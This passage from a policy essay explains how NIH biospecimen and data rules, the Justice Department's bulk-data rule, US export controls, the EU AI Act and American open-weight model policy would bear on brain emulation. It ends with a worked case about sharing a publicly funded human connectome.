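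That September, NIH (2025) extended the approach to human tissue. Since 24 October 2025, anyone holding Americans' tissue that NIH helped pay for can't share it with the same countries, even if nobody could identify the donor (UCSF, *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)*). University of Hawaii's *International Biomaterial Transportation* lists the exceptions, including one for rare and compelling cases where nobody elsewhere has the necessary equipment or skill. That exception might cover a Chinese laboratory with a brain scanner faster than any elsewhere.

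A broader Justice Department rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), took effect four days after the ban on archive access. The department says hostile governments can buy Americans' data and use it to study people's habits and financial problems. The rule prohibits Americans from knowingly selling or licensing such data in bulk to the six countries, and puts conditions on some employment, investment and supplier contracts. Whether data counts as "bulk" depends on how many Americans it describes (CustomsMobile, *§ 202.205*).

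| Type of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as proteins or RNA | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |

These thresholds make little sense for brain emulation, because they are based on the number of people in a dataset and not on how much the data reveal about each one. One complete human connectome would not count as bulk health data, although the exercise logs of 10,001 runners would.

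The rule also exempts data already available in open archives and most work done under federal grants. A company that can't sell a large collection of brain data to a Chinese buyer could therefore find that the buyer can download the same data, because someone else lawfully put it online. The exemption for grants helps explain why NIH wrote its own restrictions. *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that NIH expects researchers to recognise the risk of sharing specimens abroad even when the money came from an earlier grant.

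In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a stricter policy that would suit a connectome better. It would require controlled access for listed types of human data, with no minimum number of people. One type is imaging of the face or head, defined as visual representations that show anatomical or functional details. MRI scans would clearly qualify, and microscope images of brain slices probably would too. The wiring graph is harder to classify because it is a table of connections rather than a picture. The university holding it would have to judge whether it was sensitive or too easy to trace to a person. This is odd, because the graph is the part people need to build a model.

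Under the draft, researchers could still publish protected data openly if the donor explicitly agreed and their institution decided the risk was very low. Asking users to register wouldn't count as controlled access, and data from flies and mice would remain exempt. The comment period closed in March 2026, and NIH was still considering the draft in mid-November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*.

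### Why export controls favour open research

Export controls could be used to keep emulation technology from a rival country, but they hardly affect published work. The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of certain technology and software to other countries, and to foreign nationals inside the United States. They generally don't apply to unclassified technology and software that anyone can get without restriction. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as long as the researchers haven't accepted limits on publication for commercial or national-security reasons.

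A laboratory can therefore reduce its legal risk by being open. If it plans to publish a scanning method of a kind that the regulations control, it can explain the method to a visiting Chinese researcher without a licence, but it may need one if it has promised an investor to keep the method secret. A government that persuaded laboratories to stop publishing would bring more of their work under export control without changing the regulations.

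A laboratory that publishes the design of equipment, such as a microscope or an advanced AI chip, still needs any licence required to export the equipment itself.

In 2018 the US Commerce Department asked for advice on which emerging technologies might need new export controls. Its list of candidates included brain-computer interfaces and, as an example of AI, brain modelling. But a control on brain modelling would normally exempt published models, so the government would have to restrict a model before it was published, for example by classifying the work.

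None of these rules stops research. The nearest recent precedent for stopping it is a July 2026 US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful. NIH has paused the projects it had already identified while it writes detailed requirements. A funder could pause brain emulation work in the same way. However, officials have a reasonably clear idea of what makes a virus more dangerous, and they have no comparable test for a model of the cortex.

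### The EU AI Act and emulations

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to document how the model works, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained it on. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. That seems sensible, because outsiders can then examine the model directly. They still can't tell what it was trained on, so the other two duties remain.

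This relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model causes serious harm across society. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider then has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider may still publish the parameters, but these duties remain, and some become harder to meet because nobody can repair or recall the copies.

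Whether the Act would cover a brain emulation depends first on how it defines an AI system. The definition covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and infer from their inputs, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A working human emulation would almost certainly qualify, because it would perceive things, pursue aims and make decisions. Its owner could argue that its developers copied its way of thinking rather than designing it. A court would probably reject that argument, because nobody designs most of what a language model learns either.

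The 2024 fruit fly model is a less clear case. It follows two fixed equations and can't learn, so it resembles an ordinary physics simulation, and the Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules people wrote. But the rules people wrote for this model describe single neurons, and nobody wrote a rule for when to feed. The model probably falls outside the definition, though a version that learned would come closer to meeting it.

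The 10^25 threshold fits emulation badly because it counts computation used in training, and a copied adult did most of their learning in a biological brain. At the 2008 roadmap's lower estimate of 10^18 operations a second, an emulation running at human speed would use 10^25 operations in about four months. Whether any of those operations counted toward the threshold would depend on whether the developer was running the emulation to improve it or just to let it live.

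The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It exempts research on other systems before they reach the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A European university could therefore build, damage and repair human emulations in its own laboratory without the Act applying. The exemption would end if a company then hired out the copies, but the most dangerous period for the emulations might be over by then.

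### American policy on open-weight models

In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published a report on open-weight models, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The report assessed the risk of open weights by how much they add to the dangers that closed models and other technology already pose.

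In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published parameters, along with closed models less powerful than the best open one. Releasing a more powerful open model would therefore have exempted more closed models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

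Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan called for more open models and left developers to decide whether to release them. It argued that open American models could become a standard for business and research around the world. Unlike the NTIA's reason, this one treats openness as a way to compete with China. If an open model proved dangerous, officials would have to weigh that danger against the influence they hoped to gain.

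### How much time a restriction buys

A ban on releasing a model keeps its abilities from the public only until another developer releases something similar. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk as much as they suggest. Developers can also tune open models to do well on benchmarks, which would make the practical lag longer than the measured one. A three-month lag is only half the length of the six-month safety programme in Bostrom's example.

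A ban on open release in one country would usually delay public access by less than the full lag between closed and open models. Suppose a closed company launches a model with a dangerous ability. An American developer could release an open equivalent after three months, and a Chinese developer after five. An American ban would then delay public access by two months. If the Chinese developer was going to be first, the ban would cause no delay. A longer delay would need an agreement among all the countries with capable developers, and would last until somebody outside the agreement could afford to train an equivalent model.

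A restriction is most valuable when defenders already know how they will use the delay. Two months could be very useful for repairing a known software flaw, but hardly any legislature could write a law in that time.

Withholding a brain scan like Maria's could protect her for as long as the storage is secure, because no competitor can make an equivalent. A laboratory that withheld its method for turning scans into emulations would only delay other laboratories until one of them worked it out.

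### A publicly funded human connectome

Suppose a university maps Maria's connectome after her death with an NIH BRAIN Initiative grant instead of money from a nonprofit institute. She had explicitly agreed to open publication, and researchers in Berlin and Shanghai want to use the results.

| Result | Under the rules in force in November 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and supplementary methods | Free to read on publication | The authors decide whether to publish, but not whether to charge readers |
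| Mouse data from early trials | Share by publication or the end of the grant | The university, in a plan NIH approves |
| Images of Maria's brain | Same deadline, openly or with controlled access | The university, in a plan NIH approves |
| Wiring graph | Same deadline, openly or with controlled access | The university, in a plan NIH approves |
| Tracing software and fitted model | No clear duty to share | Mostly the university, unless the grant says otherwise |
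| Slices of her brain | No duty to share, and none may go to Shanghai without an exception | The university, within NIH's limits |

The Justice Department's rule wouldn't stop the university from publishing, since Maria is only one person and the university isn't selling anything. The usual federal rules on human research wouldn't protect her either, because she is dead. The most important choice is therefore between open and controlled access, which the university makes when it writes the plan. If it chooses open access, the researcher in Shanghai can download everything. If it puts the data in an NIH controlled-access archive, the researcher in Berlin can apply for access, but the one in Shanghai can't.

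Under the draft policy, however, Maria's explicit consent would meet only the first condition for open release of the images. The university would also have to find that the risk was very low, which would be hard to say honestly about a map that might one day reveal her memories. The draft would probably prevent the publication that Maria had agreed to and that her brother came to regret. The wiring graph might still be published if the university decided that it was neither an image nor a serious risk to her privacy.

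Once the data were under controlled access, an access committee would usually decide who could use them. Maria's brother would have a say only if the consent form or the archive's agreement gave him one. If a company in Berlin managed to build a working emulation from the data, it would have to comply with the AI Act before selling the emulation's services, but the Act wouldn't give the brother or the emulation a right to stop the sale.

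The timing is the weakest part of these rules. NIH's deadline for sharing data is the first paper or the end of the grant, perhaps decades before anyone can tell what a connectome reveals. Since October, the university can also switch from controlled to open access without asking NIH first, so NIH might learn of the change only after strangers have copied the data. The university would do better to start with controlled access and write into its agreement with the archive that nobody can make the data open access without a new review. It could still release the connectome later, when people know how to read it.
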